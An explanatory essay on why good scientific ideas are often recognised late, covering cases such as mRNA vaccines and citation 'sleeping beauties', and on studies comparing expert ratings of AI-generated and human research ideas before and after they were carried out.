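Messenger RNA (mRNA) carries instructions from genes to the parts of the cell that make proteins. If doctors can deliver it into cells, the patient's body can make a missing protein, or a harmless piece of a virus that trains the immune system. Bunk's *The beginnings of mRNA* describes experiments in 1978 that used fatty particles to carry mRNA into mouse and human cells, which then made protein from it. Few researchers thought of mRNA as a medicine, partly because they could not yet make it in a laboratory.

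The idea of mRNA vaccines and treatments had taken shape by about 1990, but two problems remained. Laboratory-made mRNA caused inflammation, and cells made too little protein from it, according to the Nobel Prize (2023) committee's background document. A funder who rejected an mRNA proposal in 1995 could therefore cite two real problems that nobody knew how to solve. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman reported that changing some of mRNA's building blocks greatly reduced the inflammation. The first mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 came into use in 2020, and their large trials convinced most people that mRNA vaccines could work.

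Researchers spent part of the fifteen years in between on development, including better particles to carry the mRNA. But the Institute for Progress, an American policy organisation, also blames limited awareness of Karikó and Weissman's findings and their difficulty bringing the work to market. The objections of the 1990s had been sound, but many people seem not to have noticed when they stopped applying.

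A minority of researchers and investors backed mRNA vaccines from early on, although the popular version has Karikó working alone while the establishment ignored her. She did struggle for grants, and the University of Pennsylvania demoted her in 1995, but hundreds of scientists worked on mRNA vaccines in the decades before the pandemic, according to *The tangled history of mRNA vaccines* (Dolgin, 2021), published in *Nature*. An excerpt from that history, reproduced in *Who Should Get the Nobel Prize For mRNA Covid Vaccine Development?* (Low, 2021), traces many of the founding patent claims to a group at the company Vical in 1989.

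### Where the years went

| Direction | Proposed | Key advance | Widely accepted | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continental drift | 1915 | 1963, magnetic stripes explained | Late 1960s | About 50 years |
| Neural networks | 1957 | 1986, a practical way to train several layers | Early 2010s | About 55 years |
| Bacteria as a cause of ulcers | 1983 | 1988, first controlled trial by Marshall's group | 1994 | About 11 years |
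| mRNA as a medicine | About 1990 | 2005, modified building blocks | 2020 | About 30 years |

Some of these dates are debatable, but in all four cases a large part of the delay came before the key advance. Better judgement could have led funders to pay for the work that produced the missing evidence, though it could not have produced that evidence by itself. Someone can doubt that an idea is true and still think it worth testing, and Marshall's idea progressed quickly because several sceptics took that view. David Forman of the Imperial Cancer Research Fund thought it crazy and set out to disprove it, but his studies linked the bacterium to stomach cancer.

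### Late recognition in the citation record

Historians pick cases because they are interesting. Citation databases make it possible to look for late recognition among millions of papers. A "sleeping beauty" is a paper that attracts little notice for years and then suddenly becomes popular. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, devised a score for this, the beauty coefficient *B*. They draw a straight line from the paper's citations in its first year to those in its peak year. For each year *t* they take the height of the line, *l*(*t*), subtract the actual citations, *c*(*t*), and divide by *c*(*t*), or by 1 if the paper had no citations that year:

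*B* = sum of [*l*(*t*) − *c*(*t*)] / max(1, *c*(*t*)), from publication to the peak year

A paper whose citations rise steadily scores zero. One with no citations until a peak of 20 in year ten scores 90. If the same peak comes in year fifty, the score is 490.

Ke and colleagues calculated *B* for 22.4 million papers and found that delayed recognition varies by degree, with no natural boundary between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. A 1906 paper by Herbert Freundlich on how substances in a solution stick to surfaces scored highest, and its citations took off in 2002. Fame does not guarantee early citations. Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen's 1935 paper on quantum mechanics is also in the top fifteen, and its citations took off in 1994.

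But a low citation count does not always mean a field has missed something. Chemists had taught Freundlich's equation for decades before 2002. Statisticians used principal component analysis, a way to summarise data with many variables, long before many of them cited Karl Pearson's 1901 paper. Some sleeping beauties are ideas so familiar that nobody cited the original until a new field took them up. For about 80% of the top 1,000 sleeping beauties, at least three quarters of the citations came from other disciplines.

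These cases give little reason to expect that any particular ignored paper will later be recognized. About 12.8 million of the 35.2 million papers in the full database, or 36%, had no recorded citations. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (van Raan, 2015) reports that a deeply ignored paper's chance of ever gaining attention falls rapidly the longer it has been ignored.

Freundlich's paper was not especially unconventional, and sleeping beauties in general are weak evidence on whether unusual work waits longer for recognition. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) tested this in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, using 661,643 papers published in 2001. For each paper, they counted the pairs of journals in its reference list that no earlier paper since 1980 had cited together, giving more weight to pairs from more distant subjects. About 89% of papers had no new pair. They called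 a paper "highly novel" if it scored in the top 1% of its field.

Over fifteen years, highly novel papers had 57% higher odds of becoming one of the 1% most-cited papers in their field than comparable papers with no new pairs. In the first two years they were less likely than other papers to be among the most cited, and they overtook them only from the fourth year. They had 95% higher odds of being among the papers most cited by other fields, but no significant advantage in their own, where they were at a disadvantage for the first seven years. They also appeared in less prestigious journals than expected.

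Despite these differences, most novel papers do not become highly cited. If an ordinary paper has a 1% chance of reaching the top 1% by citations, a novel paper with 57% higher odds has about a 1.6% chance. Highly novel papers were also more likely to be among the least cited.

The measure may also slightly overstate how well novel work does. Wang and colleagues excluded new pairs that no later paper reused within three years, though they checked whether their main results depended on this rule. Their sample also contains only published papers, so it omits any novel work that journals permanently rejected.

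### When outsiders stay away

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this claim in the life sciences. The study identified 452 eminent scientists who died while still active, at a median age of 61, and compared those scientists' 3,076 subfields with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientist was still alive.

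After a star scientist died, their former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the star's subfield, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Because collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, total output rose by about 5%, though this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. The growth came mainly from scientists who had worked in other fields. They drew on different literature, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

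Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a star at all. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that stars had used their control of grants or journals to keep outsiders out, although close colleagues with such control could still discourage newcomers after a star's death. The results also don't confirm Planck's claim about scientific revolutions. Earlier studies found little evidence that older scientists are slower to accept these revolutions, and Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their findings to fields with a different structure.

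Their study points to a loss that would not appear in any record of rejections, because many of the missing papers were probably never written while the star was alive.

### The rejections nobody remembers

A judgement about an idea can turn out in four ways.

| | The idea was good | The idea was poor |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepted** | Correct acceptance: becomes part of the field | False acceptance: wastes money and time, and sometimes becomes a cautionary tale |
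| **Rejected** | False rejection: famous if somebody later revives the idea, otherwise unknown | Correct rejection: almost always forgotten |

Stories like Wegener's are all about false rejections that somebody later corrected. To learn how often experts wrongly reject ideas, one also needs to know how many ideas they rightly rejected. Suppose a field has four famous false rejections and no others. Those mistakes make up 10% of its rejections if it rejected 40 ideas in all, but only 0.1% if it rejected 4,000.

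Estimating what share of good ideas a field rejects also requires counting the good ideas it accepted. A field that rejected four good ideas missed half of them if it accepted four others, but only 1% if it accepted 396.

In 1983 Marshall submitted a report on his bacteria to a meeting of Australian gastroenterologists. The organisers accepted 59 of the 67 submissions and rejected his, which makes them look foolish. They also rejected seven others, and nobody has had a reason to check whether those had merit. If all seven were worthless, the organisers made one mistake in eight rejections.

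Forgetting can also hide errors in the other direction. If a field rejects a good idea and nobody ever returns to it, nobody records the loss, so there could be many more false rejections than the famous ones. Researchers can avoid both problems by following every rejected item in some group, as Siler and colleagues did with manuscripts sent to medical journals. Even then, if nobody carries out a rejected proposal, there is no result to check.

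### Judging an unusual idea now

The history gives no reason to think better of an idea because experts have rejected it. Suppose 1% of unusual ideas are good, and experts reject 90% of the good ones and 99% of the poor ones. Out of 10,000 ideas, they reject 90 good ones and 9,801 poor ones, so about 0.9% of the rejected ideas are good. They accept 10 good ones and 99 poor ones, so about 9% of the accepted ideas are good. Although these experts miss most of the good ideas, their approval makes an idea about nine times as likely to be good, and their rejection barely lowers that probability. Rejection would be evidence that an idea is good only if experts rejected a larger share of good ideas than of poor ones, and none of the evidence here suggests that they do.

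The reasons for a rejection are usually more informative than the rejection itself. Some objections concern whether an effect exists, and others only how it works. Geologists could have taken the matching rocks and fossils seriously without knowing what moves continents. Science-Based Medicine's *H. pylori, Plausibility, and Greek Tragedy* makes the same distinction for medicine, where a treatment can be plausible before anyone knows its mechanism.

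Objections also differ in how much work it takes to answer them. A trial with 100 patients largely answered Marshall's critics, whereas Wegener's supporters needed surveys of the ocean floor. When an AI system proposes something odd and a small experiment could answer the main objection, running the experiment may take less work than arguing about it. When an objection is sound but may stop applying, as with mRNA in the 1990s, a laboratory can record what would have to change and revisit the idea when it does. Since novel papers tend to attract readers from other fields, it also makes sense to include a reviewer from outside the proposal's field.

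## How do experts rate AI ideas before anyone carries them out?

In the first large blind comparison, experts rated an AI system's research ideas as more novel than ideas written by other experts. Si and colleagues released the result in 2024 and presented it at ICLR in 2025. Researchers have since surveyed scientists in other fields and searched the literature to check whether such ideas are as new as they look.

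### The blind comparison

Forty-nine NLP researchers each wrote one idea within ten days. They earned $300 each, and the five whose ideas scored highest got another $1,000. Each writer chose one of seven topics, such as reducing factual errors or improving computer code, and the AI system supplied an idea on the same topic, so neither side could gain by picking more fashionable topics. All seven topics concerned prompting, improving a model's answers by changing its instructions instead of retraining it. Such ideas need little computing power to test, but they are a small part of AI research, and the results may not hold in other areas.

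Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, searched for related papers and then drafted a pool of ideas. The 49 proposals that ranked highest in the tournament formed the second group. Si picked a third group of 49 by hand from the same pool. Only 17 of these (18 according to an appendix) were also in the second group, so Si's selection differed considerably from the model's.

Writing style could have revealed which ideas came from an AI, so an LLM rewrote every proposal in the same format and tone. Si checked that the human proposals kept their content. In a small test, experts who tried to tell AI proposals from human ones were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. The AI proposals were still longer, averaging 1,186 words compared with 902 for the human ones, which might have made the AI ideas seem more thorough.

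Seventy-nine researchers wrote 298 reviews. Every reviewer saw at least one human idea and one AI idea, and nobody reviewed work from their own institution. The table gives the average scores, on scales from 1 to 10.

| Scale | Human ideas | AI ideas, ranked by the model | AI ideas, picked by Si |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
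| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

Si and colleagues compared the groups in three ways. They first treated every review as a separate data point, then averaged the reviews of each idea, and finally compared the scores each reviewer gave to the different groups, which cancels out differences in how generous reviewers are. Both AI groups scored significantly higher on novelty than the human ideas in all three tests. The hand-picked AI ideas also scored significantly higher on excitement in all three, but their higher overall score was just short of significant when the reviews of each idea were averaged. None of the differences in feasibility or expected effectiveness was significant.

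The novelty gap of 0.8 points is a little under half a standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen review of an AI idea would have a higher novelty score than one of a human idea about 63% of the time. The average AI idea still scored a little below 6, the score for an idea that is probably different enough for a new paper.

The writers also didn't submit their best ideas. Thirty-seven of the 49 came up with their idea for the study, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their past ideas. The AI proposals were selected as the best of roughly 1,400 distinct ideas. This comparison fairly tests what a laboratory could get from such a system, but it doesn't show that the model's typical idea is more novel than an expert's best one.

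Reviewers' comments suggest that the AI ideas were more novel but less practical. Many were vague about how to carry out a step, chose unsuitable test data or left out an obvious method to compare against. One AI idea called for retraining a 176-billion-parameter model, although the instructions had asked for something an ordinary academic laboratory could do. Reviewers found the human ideas more practical and closer to existing work. One reviewer wrote that a human idea wouldn't be groundbreaking but would probably work.

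### Disagreement and repetition

To measure agreement, Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two halves, used one half's scores to find the top and bottom quarters of ideas, and checked whether the other half put those ideas on the same side. The two halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. On the same measure, agreement was 66.0% for papers in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment and 71.9% for ICLR papers on language models. The team suspects that reviewers agree less about ideas because there are no results to look at.

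Reviewers agree so little that one proposal's score is weak evidence of its quality. The comparison between groups is more reliable because each group's average is based on more than 100 reviews.

LLM judges did no better at the same sorting task. The most accurate was the ranker that had chosen the AI ideas, at 53.3%, and the other four scored between 43.3% and 51.7%. These figures all match whole numbers of correct answers out of 60, which suggests the test used about 60 ideas. Random guessing would usually score between 37% and 63% on a test that size. The results therefore give no evidence that any of the judges was useful, but the test is too small to show that they were worse than people.

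The generator also repeated itself. Its instructions listed the titles of earlier ideas to avoid, but each batch contained fewer new ideas, until almost all were repeats. Even the count of about 200 distinct ideas per topic may be too high, because the program treated two ideas as duplicates only if their texts had a similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical. "Quantum Superposition Confidence Prompting" and "Quantum Superposition Prompting" scored 0.77, so they counted as two ideas, although both ask a model for several possible answers with a weight on each.

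### Scientists rating ideas for their own papers

James Evans's group at the University of Chicago ran a much larger survey, covering biology, medicine, chemistry and social science (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*). The survey started from 121,640 recent preprints, which are papers posted online before formal publication. An LLM extracted the background, the central puzzle and the authors' hypotheses from each one. The group then gave other models only the background and the puzzle and had them propose hypotheses.

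In one example, the puzzle is why groups whose members are all liable if one defaults repay small loans more reliably than similar individuals do. The paper's hypothesis was that group members monitor and pressure each other. A filter removed background text that came too close to revealing such an answer.

Each author received five AI hypotheses about their own paper and rated them from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true. They also said how likely they would be to study each one. The team invited 112,101 scientists, and 6,749 took part. The 25,139 usable sets of ratings came from 5,259 of them, fewer than 5% of those invited. Respondents resembled non-respondents in career length, publications, citations and past use of AI, but the team could not tell from the records whether respondents were more curious about AI or more hostile to it.

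The ideas came from 26 models, none newer than 2025. Nineteen were chat models that answered directly, five were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and two were "deep research" agents that search the web. Some were small enough to run on a laptop, so the average rating isn't a good guide to what the strongest current models can do.

We also can't tell from the survey whether AI ideas are better than human ones, because the raters knew the ideas came from AI and saw no human ideas for comparison. They rated novelty relative to the background they were given, so an idea could score highly even if it had already appeared in other papers. The ratings are more useful for learning what scientists want from an idea.

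### What the raters rewarded

Bao and colleagues compared ideas rated by the same scientist, so that a habit of giving high scores would not affect the results. With the other ratings held constant, willingness to study an idea rose by 0.31 points for each extra point on probability, 0.13 for each extra point on feasibility and 0.12 for each extra point on novelty.

The NLP reviewers' overall scores were almost unrelated to feasibility, so they seemed to have different priorities from the scientists in the survey. Differences in field or statistics may explain part of the contrast, but the two groups also answered different questions. The reviewers were guessing what a conference would accept, while the scientists were saying how they would spend their own time, which gave them more reason to care whether an idea would succeed.

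Scientists also preferred ideas that resembled their own hypotheses. They rated such ideas as less novel but more feasible and more likely to be true, and were more willing to pursue them even after accounting for those ratings. An increase of 0.1 in text similarity raises willingness by about 0.13 points directly, or about 0.23 including its effect through the three ratings. This is less than the effect of one extra point on probability. Bao and colleagues call resemblance the strongest single driver, but its coefficient of 1.28 is for a full unit of similarity, a much bigger step than one point on a nine-point scale.

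Differences between fields were modest. Medical scientists were about 8% more willing to take up the ideas than social scientists. Probability mattered slightly more in biology and medicine, perhaps because a failed experiment costs more there. AI ideas in social science got the lowest ratings for novelty, feasibility and probability. Bao and colleagues suggest that a model trained to reproduce common patterns does badly where scholars disagree about what they are studying.

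The most-cited scientists rated the ideas' quality about the same as the least-cited did, but were on average 0.16 points less willing to adopt them. In Bao and colleagues' estimates, most of this difference comes from social science, where willingness falls by 0.51 points between the least-cited and most-cited scientists. It falls by only 0.06 to 0.12 points in the other three fields, although the paper describes the scepticism as broadly universal.

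### Are authors the best judges or the most partial?

Bao and colleagues chose each paper's authors as judges because nobody knows more about its puzzle or has more reason to care about the answer. An author may know which explanations other groups have ruled out and which measurements are impractical. Much of this is never published, so an outside reviewer with half an hour would miss it.

Authors had usually tested their own hypothesis before rating the AI's. If the data supported it, they had good reason to think a similar idea was probably true, so their preference for similar ideas may not be vanity, even though they also have a stake in their own answer. Their greater willingness to study such ideas is harder to explain by what they knew, though it could reflect having the right equipment and skills.

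Evaluators scored medical proposals more harshly when they were near their own specialism, so closeness to a subject doesn't always make judges kinder. But those evaluators were judging other people's plans. The authors in the survey were always judging ideas on subjects they knew well, and what varied was whether the AI agreed with them.

The survey can't show how far authors' ratings reflect knowledge and how far they reflect partiality, because almost every idea had only one rater. Even with 25,139 sets of ratings, it can't be used to calculate how often two experts would have agreed. A better test would give the same ideas to the author and two other specialists, without saying which came from AI, and then see whose ratings best predicted experimental results. Until someone does this, it seems reasonable to trust authors more on feasibility than on which rival explanation deserves attention.

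### Hypotheses the models rarely proposed

For each paper, the chat models' hypotheses closely resembled each other, even when the models came from different companies, so asking several chat models instead of one adds less variety than one might expect. The reasoning models' hypotheses varied more.

Bao and colleagues found that all 26 models proposed null hypotheses even less often than human authors, who rarely propose them. A null hypothesis claims that a treatment has no effect or that two things are unrelated. For the loan puzzle, a null hypothesis would be that shared liability makes no difference, and that groups repay more reliably only because careful borrowers choose careful partners. Bao and colleagues blame the training data, since journals mostly publish positive findings and failed experiments go unpublished.

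Their request for "publishable" hypotheses may be partly responsible, since a model that has learned what journals print would reasonably avoid null results. Running the same test without that word would show how much it mattered.

In medicine and social science, the share of published abstracts without any null claim was falling before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and rose afterwards. This is consistent with LLMs discouraging null claims, but the timing alone can't show that they caused the change.

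### A model of the raters' taste

Bao and colleagues then trained a reward model on the ratings, starting from Qwen3-14B, an openly available model from Alibaba. It gives each idea a score *r* for novelty, and separate scores for feasibility and probability. The training follows the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn scores into preferences:

*probability that the rater prefers A to B* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

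Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the model so that the idea the scientist preferred gets the higher score. In most versions, the team also required a wider gap between the model's scores when the scientist's two ratings differed more.

When tested on pairs of ideas left out of its training, the biology version matched the scientist's preference 69% of the time for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability. The social science version scored 64%, 62% and 67%. Existing reward models stayed close to 50%, though an untrained LLM with web search reached about 60% when asked directly which idea was better.

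As a human benchmark, the team used reviews of 26,731 conference submissions, where different reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better 61% of the time. These reviewers scored finished papers, and each comparison mixed scores from different people, so some of the disagreement came from differences in generosity. The benchmark therefore doesn't show that the reward model is a better judge than a person.

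The reward model's input also included the scientist's own hypotheses, which conference reviewers don't have. Scientists tended to rate ideas unlike their own as more novel and ideas like their own as more probable. A model could therefore predict their ratings fairly well just by measuring how similar each idea is to the scientist's hypotheses. Testing the model without those hypotheses would show how much of its accuracy depends on them. A laboratory might use such a model to decide which ideas to show a particular scientist, but its training included no information about which ideas are true.

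### Borrowed ideas that look new

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) told 13 experts to presume that each AI idea was copied and to look for its source, rather than asking how novel it seemed. The experts examined 50 documents: 36 new proposals that Gupta and Pruthi generated with the Stanford team's software, four examples from the Stanford study, and ten papers by The AI Scientist, a system that writes whole research papers.

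The experts scored similarity from 1 to 5. A 5 meant that the method matched one or two earlier papers step by step, and a 4 meant that much of it came from two or three earlier papers without credit. They gave 18 of the 50 documents a 4 or 5. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the researchers behind the suspected sources, who confirmed 12 cases, or 24% of the documents. The pair could not reach some of the other researchers.

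One confirmed case was "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", an AI proposal from the Stanford study. It proposes to judge how sure a model is by comparing several of its answers to the same question. A 2023 paper by Lin and colleagues, *Generating with Confidence*, had already described the method. The proposal's "resonance graph" corresponds to the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix", a table of how similar the answers are to one another. The Stanford reviewers missed the match and gave the proposal an average overall score of 6, above the 4.85 average for its group.

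The review form encouraged these reviewers to search for related work, and 80 of the 298 reviews linked to earlier papers that made an idea less novel. But they spent only about half an hour on each review, so many novelty ratings must have rested largely on memory. To notice from memory that an idea isn't new, a reviewer has to have read the earlier paper, remember it, and recognise the idea under a new name. Otherwise the idea seems new and gets a higher score.

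Gupta and Pruthi's tests of automatic checks suggest that finding the paper an idea was copied from is much harder than recognising the match, and the same is probably true for people. They had an LLM disguise 480 existing papers as new proposals. When a model was given a proposal alongside its source, it recognised the copying about 89% of the time. When it had to find the source through an academic search engine, it succeeded in 51% or 69% of cases, depending on the model. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, caught none of the 36 proposals it was given. All the test proposals were copies, so the tests didn't measure false alarms.

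Unnoticed copying could explain why AI ideas scored higher than human ideas in the Stanford study. As a rough calculation, suppose 22% of the AI ideas were copies that received the average novelty score of 5.64 but deserved a 2. Correcting their scores would lower the AI average by 0.22 × 3.64, or 0.80 points, which is the whole advantage over human ideas. Among the 36 new proposals made with the same software, source authors confirmed seven cases of copying, or 19%. At that rate, only about 0.1 points of the advantage would remain.

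But some of the human ideas may also be unnoticed copies. The Stanford team threw out one of the original 50 because it paraphrased the abstract of an existing paper, and nobody searched for the sources of the other 49 as thoroughly as Gupta and Pruthi's experts did for the AI ideas. Gupta and Pruthi didn't test human proposals the same way, so we can't say that AI systems borrow more than people do.

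The 24% figure is uncertain. Experts who presume copying may find too much of it, and source authors lowered the similarity score by two or more points in four cases. Some source authors may also be quick to see their own work in someone else's. But the experts had limited time and probably missed some sources. The sample was small and drawn from the researchers' professional contacts, so the true rate could be well above or below 24%.

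One person could search for the closest earlier work and give it to the reviewers with the proposal. The reviewers would then have to judge only whether the two methods differ, which is much easier. This would help more than adding reviewers, which would not solve the problem because ten people who have all missed the same paper will agree that an idea is new.

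## What happens to the ratings once the ideas are carried out?

When researchers carried out 43 of the ideas from the 2024 comparison, the AI ideas lost the lead that reviewers had given them based on the written ideas alone. Si and colleagues presented this follow-up at ICLR in 2026. Earlier projects had each carried out only one or two AI ideas, too few to show how such ideas usually turn out.

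### From proposal to paper

Si and colleagues asked each participant which of the seven topics they preferred. They then gave each participant a random idea on one of those topics, which the participant could not exchange for a better one, and did not reveal whether a person or an LLM had written it.

Sixty-six people started and 43 finished, 19 with a human idea and 24 with an AI one. One person stopped because the idea was so vague that they would have had to invent the method themselves. The others left for personal reasons. Losing a third of the participants could distort the comparison if people were more likely to quit with one kind of idea, but the reasons people gave for leaving don't suggest this.

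Participants earned $20 an hour and a $600 bonus for finishing. They could also keep the project and publish it, so they had a reason to give the idea a fair chance. They could change the experiments but not the proposed method, and the team checked every change. On average, they made 2.9 changes to human ideas and 3.1 to AI ideas, mostly to the data, the models, the measures of success or the wording of prompts.

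Some of these changes repaired mistakes. One AI proposal named a dataset that, according to the participant, did not exist. Another relied on two text collections that lacked the social information its experiment needed. A third included a comparison with a technique that doesn't work on commercial models, because it needs access to their inner workings. The execution score therefore reflects both the idea and some expert repairs, which probably helped the AI ideas at least as much as the human ones.

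Fifty-eight NLP researchers then wrote 181 reviews without knowing where the ideas came from. They also rated how faithfully each project followed the original plan (6.48 out of 10 for human ideas and 6.42 for AI ideas) and the quality of the code (3.58 out of 5 for both). People working on AI ideas spent 94 hours on average, compared with 113 for human ideas, but knew their topics slightly better. The shorter hours may have lowered the AI ideas' scores, but the similar ratings for code and faithfulness suggest that the effect was small.

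### The scores before and after

The table gives the average scores from 1 to 10, with each idea counted once.

| Scale | Human, before | Human, after | Change | AI, before | AI, after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
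| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |

An overall score of 4 means decent work that a major conference would still reject, and a 3 means a clear rejection. The average project scored too low to be published at such a conference, whether a human or an AI proposed the idea.

After the ideas were carried out, ratings fell more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas, by 1.04 points on novelty, 1.84 on excitement, 1.83 on effectiveness and 1.35 on the overall score. All four differences are statistically significant. The human ideas then scored higher on every scale, by 0.17 to 0.66 points, but with only 43 ideas, none of those leads is statistically significant.

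These two results are compatible because the extra fall in the AI ideas' ratings is the sum of their early lead and their final deficit. On excitement, the AI ideas started 1.25 points ahead of the human ideas and finished 0.59 behind, an extra fall of 1.84 points. The early lead accounts for 58% to 83% of the extra fall, depending on the scale. So there is strong evidence that the AI ideas lost their advantage, but only weak evidence that the human ideas were better.

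The answer changes if each of the 181 reviews counts as a separate data point. Human ideas then score significantly higher on excitement, effectiveness, soundness and overall quality, though still not on novelty. But four bad reviews of one paper mostly tell us about that paper, and much less about AI ideas in general. A standard formula estimates how many independent reviews such data are worth:

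*effective number* = *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

Here *N* is the number of reviews, *m* is the number per paper, and *r* is the correlation between two reviews of the same paper. Cortes and Lawrence's figures for NeurIPS imply an *r* of about 0.50. At that correlation, 181 reviews with 4.2 per paper carry about as much information as 70 independent reviews, and the margin of error is about 1.6 times as wide as it would be if all the reviews were independent. With this wider margin, the human lead on excitement is no longer significant. Averaging the reviews of each idea first, as in the table, avoids the problem.

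### Why the AI ideas fell further

Si and colleagues compared the reviewers' comments from the two rounds. In the first round, reviewers often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that "Adaptive Confidence-Guided Prompting", an AI-generated idea, would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed significant improvements. After the experiments, a reviewer of the same idea complained that the paper gave numbers without explaining what had produced them.

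Reviewers who assume that ideas will work overrate bold ideas more than cautious ones. Suppose a bold idea deserves a 7 if it works and a 3 if it fails, while a cautious idea deserves a 5 or a 4. Reviewers who assume success give them 7 and 5. If the bold idea works one time in four and the cautious one three times in four, their average scores after execution are 4 and 4.75, which are drops of 3 points and 0.25 points. Since reviewers had found the human ideas closer to existing work, a similar effect may explain part of the gap.

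It can't be the whole explanation, because reviewers also had to forecast effectiveness directly. Their average forecast for the human ideas was almost exactly right. For the AI ideas they predicted 6.00, but the later reviewers gave 4.13, between "no better than existing methods" and "mixed results".

Reviewers of the proposals also paid little attention to how the experiments would work. Reviewers objected only after execution that one AI idea had been tested against only the simplest alternatives, that another used different measures from earlier studies, and that a third needed a great deal of computing. Most of these faults were visible in the written plans, but they are easier to overlook when there are no results to explain.

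Six of the 24 AI ideas called for people to judge a model's output, but participants used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. None of the human ideas needed this change. For "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting", a reviewer thought the planned analysis with native speakers could be a major contribution. The participant used an LLM judge instead, and a later reviewer said that without human ratings it was hard to tell whether the outputs had improved. A lab with more money might have kept the native speakers, so part of the drop in that idea's rating reflects the budget. But leaving out all six ideas does not change the main result.

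The fall in the AI ideas' novelty scores is harder to explain, since the methods had not changed. Newer papers may have made some ideas less novel, because reviewers in the second round could count work published up to December 2024, but the human ideas were just as old and kept their novelty score. The second group of reviewers also spent longer on each project and could read the code, so they may have recognised borrowed methods that the first group missed.

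The reviewers' comments show how the two kinds of review differ more clearly than they explain why the AI ideas' ratings fell more. Reviewers became stricter about experiments for both groups of ideas, so this strictness would explain the gap only if the AI ideas had more of the faults that reviewers noticed only in the second round.

### Luck and selection

Scores can also fall because of regression to the mean, a purely statistical effect. If someone picks ideas for their high scores, some of those ideas will have happened to get generous reviewers, and new reviewers will tend to score them lower.

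The way the ideas were chosen rules out most of this. In 2024, Si and colleagues picked the AI ideas, with the LLM ranker or by hand, before any reviewer had scored them. The execution study then assigned ideas at random within each topic. A high reviewer score therefore did not help an idea get selected at either stage.

The draw still happened to favour the AI ideas. The 24 that participants carried out had scored 6.00 on expected effectiveness, while the two full AI groups averaged 5.47 and 5.55. The 19 human ideas had scored 4.83, compared with 5.13 for all 49. If these differences were pure luck, they could account for up to 0.83 of the 1.83 points by which the AI ideas fell further than the human ones. The same rough calculation gives at most 0.62 of the 1.35 points on the overall score, 0.61 of the 1.84 on excitement and 0.07 of the 1.04 on novelty. Regression to the mean may well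 have exaggerated the gap, but more than half of it remains on every scale. A new analysis of the individual scores would be needed to tell whether the remaining gap is still significant.

Selection is a related effect that is harder to rule out. The AI ideas were the best-looking of a large pool, whereas each human writer submitted one idea. Choosing the most appealing proposals favors those that look better than they are, provided the selector is misled by the same things as the reviewers. The LLM ranker agreed with the reviewers only slightly more often than chance, so its choices probably added little to the effect. Si's own choices scored half a point higher overall than the ranker's, so the effect could be larger for them. Carrying out a random sample of AI ideas from the unranked pool would show how much of the fall in ratings comes from selection.

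### Do the first scores predict the second?

The first scores can still be useful even if the average falls. If every idea had lost exactly two points, the highest-rated idea before execution would still have been the highest-rated afterwards. Si and colleagues therefore also calculated how closely the scores before and after execution were related within each group.

| Correlation between ideation and execution scores | Novelty | Excitement | Effectiveness | Overall |
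|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI ideas | −0.02 | −0.32 | 0.17 | −0.09 |
| Human ideas | −0.08 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.16 |

None of these correlations is statistically distinguishable from zero. With 24 ideas, two unrelated scores would give a correlation between −0.40 and 0.40 in 95% of samples, and with 19 ideas, between about −0.46 and 0.46. So the −0.32 for excitement is not good evidence that the most exciting AI ideas turned out worst.

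The sample is also too small to rule out a useful relationship. For the overall scores of human ideas, the true correlation could be as high as 0.57. Noise in the reviews would lower the measured correlation, which on average can be no higher than the square root of the product of the two scores' reliabilities. If the reliability were 0.4 for the first scores and 0.7 for the second, the measured correlation would be only about 0.53 even if the ideas' real quality never changed.

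Still, choosing among these 24 AI ideas by their overall ideation scores would have worked no better than choosing at random.

### How far the result extends

The AI ideas all came from one 2024 model and all concerned prompting. A newer model might write better experiment plans or propose fewer human studies that are too expensive to run. In fields where an experiment takes years, reviewers may also think harder about whether it will work.

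The rule against changing the method kept the comparison clean, but researchers usually adjust the method when a first attempt fails, and many good papers come out of that. An idea that scored poorly after three months might have produced useful results if the researcher had been allowed to revise it.

The execution score is better informed than the ideation score, but it is still the opinion of a few reviewers about a short paper.

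### Agents that test their own ideas

Paying 43 researchers for three months is expensive, and AI agents can now do much of the work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had an agent try to answer the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS. Neither paper was public yet, so the agent could not look up the answers. The first question was about the personas that LLMs adopt and how far people can control them. The second was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was built for.

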